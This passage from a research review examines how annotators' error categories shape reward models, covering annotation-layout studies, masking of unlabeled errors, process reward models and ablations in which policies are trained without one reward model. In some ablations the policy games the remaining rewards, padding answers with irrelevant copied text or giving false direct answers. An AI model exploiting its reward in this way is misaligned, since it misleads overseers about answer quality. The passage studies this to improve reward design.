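Annotators marked both categories less often on the shared screen than on separate screens, which suggests that they overlooked some cases or stopped after ticking one box. If the shared screen had only moved marks between categories, they would have marked one more often and the other less. The study has no independent standard for which marks are correct, however, so the extra marks on separate screens could also be mistakes.

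Kern and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on separate-screen labels agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed with the model trained on one-screen labels at 0.68 to 0.75. The one-screen model was also the least accurate at predicting offensive-language labels, including those from its own layout. It did not stand out in the same way for hate speech.

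Fewer marks don't always mean that annotators missed more errors, because they may notice a borderline case and choose not to mark it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional rules, including a dress code and a school meal policy, each of which prohibited three features. One group didn't see the rule and said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule, judged whether an item broke it, and then picked the features that justified the judgment. For each rule, 20 people per group judged each of 2,000 images or comments.

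Asking annotators about features produced more violations than asking them whether a rule was broken. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. It remained when the annotators asked about features were told what their judgments were for. Those who judged whether the rule was broken knew which features to look for, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could hurt someone.

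Models trained on the feature marks also found violations more often than people who directly judged whether the rule was broken. Training on those marks reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. Similarly, a reward model trained on separate error categories could judge an answer more strictly than its annotators would if they judged it as a whole.

### Errors that annotators put in another category

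Studies of how sentences connect give the clearest evidence that errors are likely to move between categories when the task design changes. When two sentences have no connecting word, a reader has to infer whether the second gives, say, a reason or a contrast. Annotators record their reading by supplying a word such as "because". In *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues collected labels for 1,200 such connections using two task designs. Each design pushed annotators toward certain categories and was better at bringing out some categories than others.

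A fixed list can make labels more varied, as Yung and Demberg (2024) found in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* when they relabeled an entire collection of texts. In over 130,000 annotations, people who could supply any connecting word often settled on common ones, while people who chose from a list gave more varied answers. A list can therefore remind annotators of possibilities they wouldn't have thought of, as the persistence view predicts. These studies show annotators choosing different categories for the same text. They provide little evidence about missed errors, because the researchers had already picked out the connections for annotators to interpret.

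Scoring annotations both with and without their categories can separate what annotators mark from how they categorize it. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) had a language model mark disease names and sort them into categories, such as specific diseases and classes of disease. The researchers scored its work once with the category required to match and once with the category ignored. Names that counted only in the second score were ones the model had found but miscategorized. The gap between the scores was large enough for the researchers to call category confusion a potentially major problem.

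Human annotators can also mark one fault under several categories. When Hosking and colleagues paired answers with the wrong questions, annotators marked more factual errors in addition to marking the answers as irrelevant. A classifier trained on those marks might penalize an irrelevant answer twice.

### Errors that have no place on the form

Annotators sometimes can't record everything they see because the form doesn't allow it. The tweets that Kern and colleagues used came from an earlier project that treated hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive, so an annotator who saw both in a tweet could record only one. Kern and colleagues dropped that restriction, but all their layouts had the same two categories, so we can't tell from their comparison what happens when a category is missing.

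Translation researchers have tested this more directly by comparing error marking with and without categories. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and assign it a category, such as terminology or style. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) dropped the categories, asked annotators to mark every problem as minor or major, and added a special tag for omissions.

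If professionals often noticed errors that MQM had no category for, those working without categories should have marked more errors. The evidence is mixed. Two groups without categories marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment of German text, while a group using MQM categories marked 0.53. An earlier group using MQM on the same segments had marked 3.37, more than six times as many as the later MQM group. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two MQM groups mainly to the annotators.

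So the choice of annotators mattered more here than the presence of categories. This fits the spillover view's prediction that people react to faults with or without a list. But MQM's categories are meant to be comprehensive, so the effect of removing them is little evidence of what a short list with large gaps would do. The groups also contained different people with different experience, and they could have marked different errors even if they made a similar number of marks.

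An open comment box could capture problems that don't fit the categories. Hosking and colleagues included one in their error form and asked annotators to mention any other factors that affected their overall score. Comparing such comments with the listed errors would help distinguish problems annotators overlooked from those they noticed but had no category for. The box would work best if annotators saw it only after they had finished marking, because asking about other problems prompts them to look for more.

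### Whether more detailed instructions help

The examples used to explain a task can narrow what people do, even if the task is broad. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers wrote to test language understanding. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, such as "how long". About 61% of the items crowdworkers then wrote contained the same pattern.

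That similarity could simply reflect the subject, so the researchers also ran a small experiment with ten graduate students. In a task about event duration, 68% of the students' questions used "how long" when the instructions included examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. In a task about identifying whom or what a text refers to, 32% of the questions began with "What is the name" with examples, compared with 8% without.

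The narrowing also affected trained models. When Parmar and colleagues trained a language model only on questions with the common pattern, it scored about 25% lower on questions without that pattern, and a larger model scored about 8% lower. The study's annotators wrote questions and did not mark errors, so it can't show any of the three effects on unlisted errors. But it suggests a risk for error taxonomies. If every example of a factual error is a false date, annotators may mainly check dates.

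Detailed definitions can also help people agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) compared three sets of instructions for identifying hateful posts. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinion, 0.15 when they had a short definition, and 0.78 when they had detailed guidelines. Giving annotators only a category's name and a one-line definition may therefore do little to make their marks consistent. Higher agreement doesn't show that annotators found more of the real cases, since people can agree on an incomplete rule.

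Models respond to guidelines too. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compared models given only a short task description and the names of the things to mark with models also given the guidelines written for human annotators. The guidelines substantially improved performance on every dataset. Both groups of models had the category names, so the gain came from explaining the categories.

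He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found the opposite for training data. Their annotator was also a model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored answers under six prompts. For each prompt, they turned the scores into preference pairs, trained the same smaller model on them with DPO, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of skills such as conversation, reasoning and coding. The average rose from 34.0 before this training to 43.5 with the simplest prompt, which asked for one score for one answer. It rose only to 40.3 with the most elaborate prompt, which had the annotator compare two answers, follow fine-grained guidelines and explain its scores. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that checklists restrict the annotator's judgment.

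Most of that gap came from switching from scoring one answer at a time to scoring two, which lowered the average by 2.0 points with no guidelines in either case. Adding general guidelines to the paired prompt lowered it by 0.2, and replacing general guidelines with fine-grained ones, when explanations were already required, lowered it by 0.9. None of the six prompts combined fine-grained guidelines with scoring a single answer. A language model wrote the fine-grained guidelines, so their quality may have limited the result.

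The 0.9-point loss is still evidence that more detail doesn't always produce better training data. But He and colleagues measured the trained model's general ability, not which errors the annotator caught. Guidelines could help an annotator find more false dates while making its scores depend less on other qualities that benchmarks reward. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the annotator missed errors, assigned them to different categories, or noticed them but couldn't record them.

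### Whether annotators have a stable judgment

Simple scoring relies on annotators having consistent opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, the researchers looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

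The wording of a request also affected its score. PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful requests are, compared requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Annotators who were more consistent rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, verdicts that depend on which annotators are included are a poor basis for deciding which faults a reward model should penalize.

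Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable overall preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they are most concerned about questions of value. Naming the category "harmful" doesn't prevent inconsistency, because the PluriHarms annotators were already rating harm. A concrete category such as "wrong color" should be less vulnerable, though the study didn't test one. It compared a person's judgments across occasions or wordings without varying a list of errors, so it can't identify any of the three effects. The researchers also didn't train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

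## Whether reward models penalize errors they had no labels for

When annotators leave an error unmarked because it has no category, the reward model usually trains on it as acceptable text.

### How an unmarked error becomes an example of good text

Suppose a classifier for false objects learns from 1,000 sentences about images, each labeled "has error" or "no error". Of these, 200 mention an object that isn't in the image, 100 get a color wrong but have no other errors, and 700 have no errors. If the taxonomy covers only objects, annotators label the 100 sentences with wrong colors "no error", just like the 700 correct ones.

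Early in training, the classifier might pick up a general sign of error, such as a mismatch between text and image, and give wrong colors a 60% probability of being errors. Its loss on such a sentence is $-\log(1-0.6)$, or 0.92. Lowering the probability to 10% cuts the loss to 0.11, so training pushes it down. If $z$ is the classifier's raw score and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the resulting probability of an error, the strength of that push is

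$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = p$$

Training on "no error" labels teaches the classifier not to penalize unlabeled errors, and the effect is strongest on those it was most inclined to penalize. This directly counteracts spillover from labeled errors to unlabeled ones.

Developers could instead mask these sentences, leaving them out of the loss. Training would then not push the predicted probability of an error up or down for wrong colors, so it could stay at 60%. If the classifier predicts an error whenever the probability exceeds 50%, a sentence with a wrong color would get a reward of -1 after masking but +1 after training on the "no error" label. However, developers can mask only the faults that someone has noticed.

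The wrong labels do this damage only if the classifier can tell wrong colors from false objects. If it can't, it gives both the same probability of error. With 200 false objects labeled "has error" and 100 wrong colors without that label, the best probability is 67%, so wrong colors still get -1. With 100 false objects and 200 wrong colors, it is 33%, and even the false objects get +1. A classifier that can separate the two learns to give wrong colors a probability near zero. With this kind of labeling, a more capable reward model may therefore show less spillover, whereas Kundu and colleagues found that larger models generalized better from general principles.

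When people are free to mention a feature, it can be reasonable to infer from their silence that it doesn't matter to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a method that learns from people's reasons for their choices. If someone prefers a mushroom because of its color and shape, the method infers that its weight probably doesn't matter to them. But an annotator whose list of error categories covers only objects has no way to mention color, so the absence of a mark is no evidence that color doesn't matter.

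Training on overall preferences avoids the false label and can teach a reward model to penalize errors that annotators had no label for. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of descriptions, exactly one description has a wrong color, and annotators choose the other one in 65 pairs, with all other differences balancing out. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits these choices is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or 0.62 points in favor of the correct color. The reward model therefore learns to penalize wrong colors without a label for them. It would not learn this penalty if annotators didn't notice colors, or if both descriptions in every pair made the same mistake.

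### What image reward models learn to accept

In M-HalDetect, a dataset of image descriptions that Gunjal and colleagues collected in 2023, any words an annotator didn't mark counted as accurate. The model InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions for each of 4,000 images, and ten trained annotators labeled parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. The "inaccurate" label covered nonexistent objects, wrong descriptions and implausible analysis.

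Counting unlabeled text as accurate was mostly harmless here, because the text annotators skipped tended to be punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features". The broad "inaccurate" label also covers more errors than an objects-only list, since it includes mistakes such as a wrong color. When the researchers prepared labels for whole sentences, they counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was labeled inaccurate or unsure.

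Testing a reward model against its own labels can hide what it has learned to accept. The two-class version gave very high scores to subjective commentary, yet it classified 79.2% of sentences correctly, against 71.4% for the three-class version. The three-class task is harder, and when the researchers merged the three-class model's answers into two classes, the two models did about equally well. These accuracy figures did not reveal the problem with commentary because the two-class test also counted commentary as accurate.

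The reward model did generalize to descriptions written by other image models. For each image, the researchers generated 16 descriptions and kept the one with the best reward score. People then checked the results on 50 new images.

| Model writing the descriptions | Truthful content without selection | Truthful content, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 71% | 82% |
| LLaVA | 80.5% | 83.4% |
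| mPLUG-OWL | 47.6% | 70.7% |

By these figures, the share of false content fell by 15% for LLaVA and 44% for mPLUG-OWL, although the paper's abstract gives 57% for the latter. What the reward model learned about false statements in InstructBLIP's descriptions carried over to those of other models. But the people checking the descriptions used the same labeling instructions as the annotators, so the test covered no new kinds of error. Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that some descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, and none of their labels covers vagueness.

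RLHF-V, another method from 2023, had people correct segments of a description without using error types. The policy then trained on the original and corrected versions with a form of DPO, where the reward is implicit in how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. An annotator who notices a wrong color can fix it without a category for it. If the annotator overlooks the color, the same words appear in both versions and largely cancel out of the comparison. Overlooking an error therefore has roughly the same effect as masking it, rather than making it an example of good text.

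In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to label each sentence of a description for false objects, attributes or relationships and to rate each error's severity from 1 (minor detail) to 3 (major error). Sentences with none of these errors got the label "No hallucination" and a severity of 0. They trained a detector on these labels and used a second model to rewrite descriptions to remove the errors the detector found.

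An error that GPT-4 fails to label affects the detector more than the preference comparison. If a description misreads a street sign and GPT-4 doesn't fit the mistake under one of the three types, the detector learns that the sentence is fine. The rewriting model works from the detector's findings, so it will probably leave the mistake alone. The mistake then appears in both the original and the rewritten description, and the preference pair gives little reason to penalize or favor it.

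Unlabeled errors also affect the penalty through the severity ratings. The researchers average severity over all sentences in a description and use the result to strengthen the penalty on the original version. A three-sentence description with one major error has an average severity of 1. If it had three more sentences, each with an unlabeled error, the average would fall to 0.5 because those sentences count as error-free. The penalty for the labeled error would then be weaker, even though the description would be worse.

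Severity ratings still helped overall, reducing the share of the trained model's responses that contained a false object from 6.7% to 5.3%. Although relationship errors had their own category, the trained model improved little on them. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of relationship errors in the training pairs.

On a test set that the researchers labeled by hand, the detector distinguished false segments from correct ones with 87.3% accuracy, which fell to 74.3% when it also had to name the error type. The test included only the three types the detector had trained on, so it did not measure whether the detector would also flag unlisted errors.

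### Error types in mathematical reasoning

The evidence from mathematics is more detailed, because some researchers test reward models on many kinds of error separately. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built a test of 6,216 problems for these models by having GPT-4o insert specific faults into correct solutions. One fault is the redundant step, which adds nothing but doesn't make the solution wrong. Training a reward model only on whether steps are correct gives it no signal to penalize redundant ones.

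The table compares average scores on redundant steps with scores on steps that contradict established facts. The score combines how well a model identifies faulty steps and how well it recognizes good ones.

| Judge | Redundant steps | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 84.8 | 4.6 |
| 14 open process reward models | 50.5 | 61.5 | 11.0 |
| 7 open language models prompted to find errors | 51.0 | 56.4 | 5.4 |

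The reward models' gap is about twice as large as the other models' gap. One would expect this if training on correctness labels teaches a reward model to accept redundancy. But the two groups of models differ in many other ways, and redundant steps may be harder for any judge to spot. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), both process reward models and general language models had more trouble with redundant steps than with other errors in the same type of reasoning. The paper suggests that such steps look normal on the surface.

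*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests what error types add, using a reward model that first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation, and whether it contradicts the question or earlier steps. The model then uses these two predictions as input to predict whether the step is both correct and useful for solving the problem. This third prediction can catch a fault that neither error type covers.

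Most of the training data came from solutions in which people had rated each step as good, acceptable but unhelpful, or wrong. A language model then labeled the wrong steps with error types. If it found no error of any type in a step that people had rated wrong, the researchers discarded the example. This is close to masking, and the researchers could do it because the human ratings identified a step as wrong even when the model assigned it no error type.

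The researchers used Song and colleagues' test to compare the full model with two simpler ones. No version has a separate error type for redundancy or circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions and similar errors.

| What the reward model predicts | Redundancy and circular reasoning | Soundness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then correctness | 58.9 | 70.8 | 67.7 |
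| One general error label, then correctness | 56.9 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Correctness only | 62.1 | 65.7 | 64.9 |

The model with error types scored 5.1 points higher than the correctness-only model on soundness but 3.2 points lower on redundancy and circular reasoning. The same pattern appeared when both models trained only on the human-rated solutions, where it scored 3.8 points higher on the first measure and 6.4 lower on the second. The reward model itself seems to have become better at detecting listed errors at the expense of unlisted ones.

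The middle row complicates that reading. If the particular categories had caused the harm, merging the two error types into one general label should have reduced it, but the score on redundancy and circular reasoning fell further, to 56.9. The order of the predictions is the more likely cause. The model judges whether a step is useful after predicting whether it contains an error, and a prediction of no error may make the model more likely to approve the step. The experiment therefore suggests that checking for listed errors first can weaken the penalty on other faults, but it doesn't show that a different list would change which faults are penalized too little.

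Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, came closer to removing one category at a time. They trained six classifiers, one each for calculation errors, false facts, fabrications, logical contradictions, conflicts with the question, and conflicts with the instructions. Llama-3-70B had inserted the errors into correct solutions. The researchers then combined the classifiers' scores to choose among 64 candidate solutions to each problem.

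On MATH, a set of difficult competition-style problems, the six classifiers picked a correct solution 58% of the time. Removing any one of them lowered this to between 53% and 56%, and removing the one for calculation errors lowered it most. A single classifier trained on the same solutions without error types reached 54%. The typed system therefore lost much or all of its advantage over the untyped one when a category was missing.

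Removing one classifier lowered accuracy, so the other five did not fully make up for its absence. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many errors of the missing type got through, so we can't tell how much the others compensated. They also removed each classifier after training, without retraining the others on data in which that error counted as correct. In a separate test, classifiers trained on easier problems did almost as well on MATH as those trained on MATH itself. This shows transfer to harder problems, but the six kinds of error stayed the same.

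### What overall preferences put into a reward model

A reward model trained on overall preferences can learn to penalize something that no one put on a list, but only if the answers in a pair differ in it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates what a dataset can measure from what annotators prefer. In two of the datasets it covers, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction about starting conversations on values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in topic. The choice of answers, like a list of error categories, therefore helps determine what a reward model can learn to penalize.

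The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the differences. This small neural network represents each pair of answers by a few recurring contrasts. A language model described each contrast in words, and a regression estimated its effect on people's choices, controlling for answer length. In LMArena, where members of the public vote between answers from two models, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to harmful requests.

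The researchers then showed that this preference affects a reward model. On a safety test, a model trained on the original votes preferred the safe answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between refusing and complying, then retrained the model. It now preferred the safe answer 46.2% of the time, with no significant loss on the other skills tested. The original model had learned from the votes to penalize refusals, although the voters had no category for penalizing them.

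This supports the claim that reward models learn traits that annotators had no labels for, but they may learn to penalize a good trait or penalize a trait too broadly. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could penalize such answers even when sustainability matters to the question.

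Movva and colleagues' results show that reward models learn preferences about refusals and tone without labels for them, but the same may not be true of factual errors. The study removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because its method is unlikely to detect correctness. Its results therefore don't show that reward models learn to penalize unlabeled factual errors, such as a wrong date.

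In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared the same kind of reward model before and after training on 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo tagged the answers for those two intended features and 17 unintended ones, including eloquence and positive tone. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the reward, with the others held constant. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterward. Eloquence still raised the reward after training, but by 0.81 points instead of 1.40.

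The reward model also penalized sexually explicit content and privacy violations, which the researchers had classed as unintended features. This is weak evidence of spillover, because annotators could reasonably have considered both harmful. Harmlessness is a broad category, and it covers many faults that would have to be listed separately in a scheme of specific errors.

Even after training, the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Some of those choices may have been unreliable. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model matched it neither time. So even when annotators' instructions cover a fault, a reward model can miss it because their choices were noisy.

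In a final test, Revel and colleagues had a language model change the style of the answers in 1% of the pairs, and kept only cases where the tags for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of the reward model switching to the other answer rose by 13%. An unlisted quality can therefore change the score, but the effect here was small.

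### The missing test

A direct test would be to train a reward model on some error categories and measure whether it also penalizes the others. None of these studies of error types did this, though other studies may have. The closest result is still from Kundu and colleagues, whose largest reward model also penalized traits that its principles didn't name, such as narcissism. That model learned by comparing answers, so its training data included no narcissistic answers labeled as free of error.

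To separate the effects of missing labels from those of false ones, researchers would need to train three versions of the same classifier on sentences with false objects and wrong colors. The first would get error labels for both categories. The second would get them only for false objects, with every wrong color labeled "no error", as in ordinary typed feedback. The third would also get them only for false objects, but with the wrong colors masked. All three would score new sentences with wrong colors.

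If the third version penalized wrong colors and the second didn't, the reward model would be able to penalize errors it had no labels for, and the labeling would be preventing it from doing so. If neither version penalized them, masking wouldn't help, and developers would have to add the category. M-HalDetect can't support this test without new annotation, because its "inaccurate" label doesn't separate objects from colors. The sentence labels that Xiao and colleagues collected come much closer to supporting it, because they have separate types for objects and attributes.

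## What happens when one error category is dropped from question answering

Wu and colleagues trained a question-answering model with three reward models, one per error category. They then repeated the training with each reward model removed in turn to find out what happens to the trained policy when a category goes unrewarded.

### Three categories at three levels of text

The questions were factual but ambiguous, such as "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", which has two answers because two people held the office that year. Each came with Wikipedia passages containing the information a good answer needed. The policy was T5-large, a small language model that the researchers first fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with human-written answers. Fifteen selected crowdworkers then marked errors in its answers to other questions.

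| Category | Quality it protects | Text scored at once | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Relevance | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Factuality | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Completeness | Whole answer | 85% |

Annotators didn't check text for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. These errors made up 76% of those marked, so much of the text was never fact-checked. The researchers masked sentences that had only these marks, to keep the factuality model from treating unchecked text as accurate. They could do this because the marks showed which text annotators had skipped.

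The researchers trained the completeness model on pairs of answers. Annotators had corrected the policy's answers, and the researchers identified which passage sentences each corrected answer drew on, then ranked newly sampled answers by their use of those sentences. The model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. A reward model trained on overall preferences had more than twice as many training pairs but picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

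Wu and colleagues say this supports their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than judging it for one fault. But the tests for the two models used different kinds of labels. A fixed procedure generated the completeness labels, while people produced the preference labels by weighing every fault they could find. The gap shows that completeness was easier to learn, but not that it was closer to what people wanted.

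### Removing one reward model at a time

The relevance and factuality scores below are the shares of text that the corresponding reward model classified as error-free. The completeness score is its reward model's average output, which has no natural zero, so only differences between completeness scores are meaningful.

| Reward models used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
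|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | **0.249** | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | **0.640** | -0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | **0.123** | 94 |

Each dropped quality (in bold) scored lower than it did with all three reward models, as expected from the theorem on unscored qualities. Relevance and factuality also ended up worse than before training, so they are cases of displacement. Completeness improved slightly without its own reward, about 29% as much as it did with one, which is a modest case of spillover.

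Changes in answer length don't account for the two losses. Multiplying each score by the average length gives a rough measure of how much text of each kind an answer contained. Without the relevance model, relevant text fell only from about 50 to 45 units while irrelevant text rose from 47 to 135, so the policy mainly added irrelevant material to what it already produced. Without the factuality model, answers became 19% shorter but contained about 10% more text in sentences classified as false.

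In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that capsized in 2012. The passages give about $2 billion as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Without the relevance model, the policy recounted the salvage operation date by date and gave the $2 billion figure twice. Without the factuality model, it answered in one sentence that raising the ship cost $2 billion. Without the completeness model, it correctly explained what the figure covered but left out the accident. It also gave a handover date that belongs to a different ship, so the factuality reward didn't prevent every false statement.

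### Why completeness survived

Relevance resembles precision, the share of an answer that belongs in it, and completeness resembles recall, the share of the needed information that the answer contains. Adding text tends to raise recall and lower precision. Rewarding factuality could have favored shorter or longer answers, but in this experiment it favored longer ones because the policy could earn the reward by copying sentences from the passages.

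The strength of that incentive can be calculated from the standard reward weights, which were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. A sentence without commas or semicolons receives one relevance score and one factuality score, each +1 or -1. If the sentence is accurate but irrelevant and copied from a passage, it earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2 over not writing it. The completeness reward is added once for the whole answer.

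| Reward models used | Accurate but irrelevant sentence | False but relevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +0.2 | -0.2 |
| Without relevance | +0.5 | -0.5 |
| Without factuality | -0.3 | +0.3 |
| Without completeness | +0.2 | -0.2 |

Without the relevance model, copying almost anything from the passages raises the policy's reward. Without the factuality model, copying background information lowers the reward, and giving false direct answers raises it. More than 80% of the factual errors that people marked were in direct answers rather than background information, so the relevance reward moved the policy toward the kind of text in which it was most often wrong. This explains why false statements became more common than before training.

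Dropping the completeness model leaves both amounts unchanged. The factuality reward still favors sentences taken from the passages, which often contain the information a complete answer needs. Factuality and completeness were complementary here, while relevance traded off against both.

### When a listed category still gets worse

Wu and colleagues also kept all three reward models and changed only the weight on relevance. The next table gives scores on a separate set of questions.

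| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | -0.053 | |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | -0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

When relevance had a weight of 0.4, completeness fell below its starting value, even though it had its own category, a trained reward model and the same weight as in the other runs. At a weight of 0.2, relevance itself fell below its starting value. These results again fit the arithmetic, since a copied sentence with two irrelevant parts loses 0.3 overall at the highest relevance weight and gains 0.1 at the lowest. So a model can still get worse on a listed error if another category outweighs it, and removing a category is the extreme case of giving it too little weight.

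With all three reward models, relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps of training and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Stopping at step 250 would have produced a different trade-off from training until the scores settled.

Collecting overall preferences didn't avoid the problem. Annotators compared pairs of answers based on all the errors they could find, and the researchers trained a policy on those choices. In a human check of answers to 200 test questions, this policy made far fewer factual errors than the starting model but more errors of irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, even though annotators had been free to count those errors. The annotators may have cared more about facts and completeness, or the reward model, which was 57.2% accurate, may have failed to learn that irrelevance mattered. Even on overall preference, the policy trained on all three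 error categories did slightly better than the one trained on preferences, with its answers rated better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in the rest.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

People evaluated the main systems but not the versions with a reward model removed. The scores for those versions come from the reward models, and the relevance and factuality models classified only 69.6% and 77.8% of text correctly, respectively. Policies are less likely to have exploited the reward models behind the bold scores in the ablation table, because no policy was trained against the model that produced its bold score. A more serious worry is that the answers no longer resembled those the reward models learned from, especially when they nearly doubled in length. Wu and colleagues declined to score ChatGPT's answers with these models for a similar reason.

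ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written answer and doesn't depend on the reward models. It fell from 43.1 to 38.5 without the relevance model, which supports the finding that those answers got worse. Without the factuality model it was almost unchanged at 43.2, but word overlap is a poor test of whether a statement is true.

The experiment also kept the annotators' error categories the same and removed only reward models. Without an irrelevance category, annotators would have fact-checked the text they skipped as irrelevant, so the factuality model would have learned from different data. The ablation therefore shows only the effect on the last stage of training, after annotators have marked the errors.

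T5-large is far weaker than current models, and its tendency to copy passages matters to the result. Later work with the same questions doesn't necessarily remove this limitation. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) also used T5 models, none larger than T5-large, and also relied on reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness. Evidence about newer models has to come from other tasks.

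### Training on one quality of a summary

In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a more capable model, on one quality at a time, which goes further than removing one category. A larger Llama model checked summaries for faithfulness (the share of sentences the source supports), completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness (the share of sentences that contain a key fact). For each quality, they paired summaries that scored high on it with summaries that scored at least 20 percentage points lower, then trained on these pairs with DPO.

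| Quality used in training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |

Four of the six changes in qualities that training ignored were smaller than 0.02, so those qualities barely changed. Training for conciseness replaced some errors with omissions, which lowered completeness by 0.090. Training for faithfulness also raised conciseness substantially, by 0.236.

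That spillover may come from training on preference pairs. If the more faithful summary in a pair also tends to be more focused, the policy learns both differences. Wu and colleagues' classifiers each scored only their own category, which made this less likely. In both experiments, saying only what is needed conflicted with saying everything that is needed. But training for faithfulness barely affected completeness in the summaries, while the factuality reward in Wu and colleagues' ablation seems to have increased it.

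Song and colleagues also tested whether naming the qualities helps. They compared feedback that gave one overall score from 1 to 5 with feedback that scored each of the three qualities on the same scale. They then averaged the three scores. Human evaluators gave the resulting summaries almost identical average scores, 0.820 and 0.819. The average rose to 0.879 when the feedback model checked individual sentences and key facts for the same three qualities. The gain came from closer checking, not from the category names, though averaging the three scores before choosing pairs may have hidden much of what the names added.

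### Precise answers to a different question

For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long factual answers. During training, a program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the search results supported, the basic reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}$$

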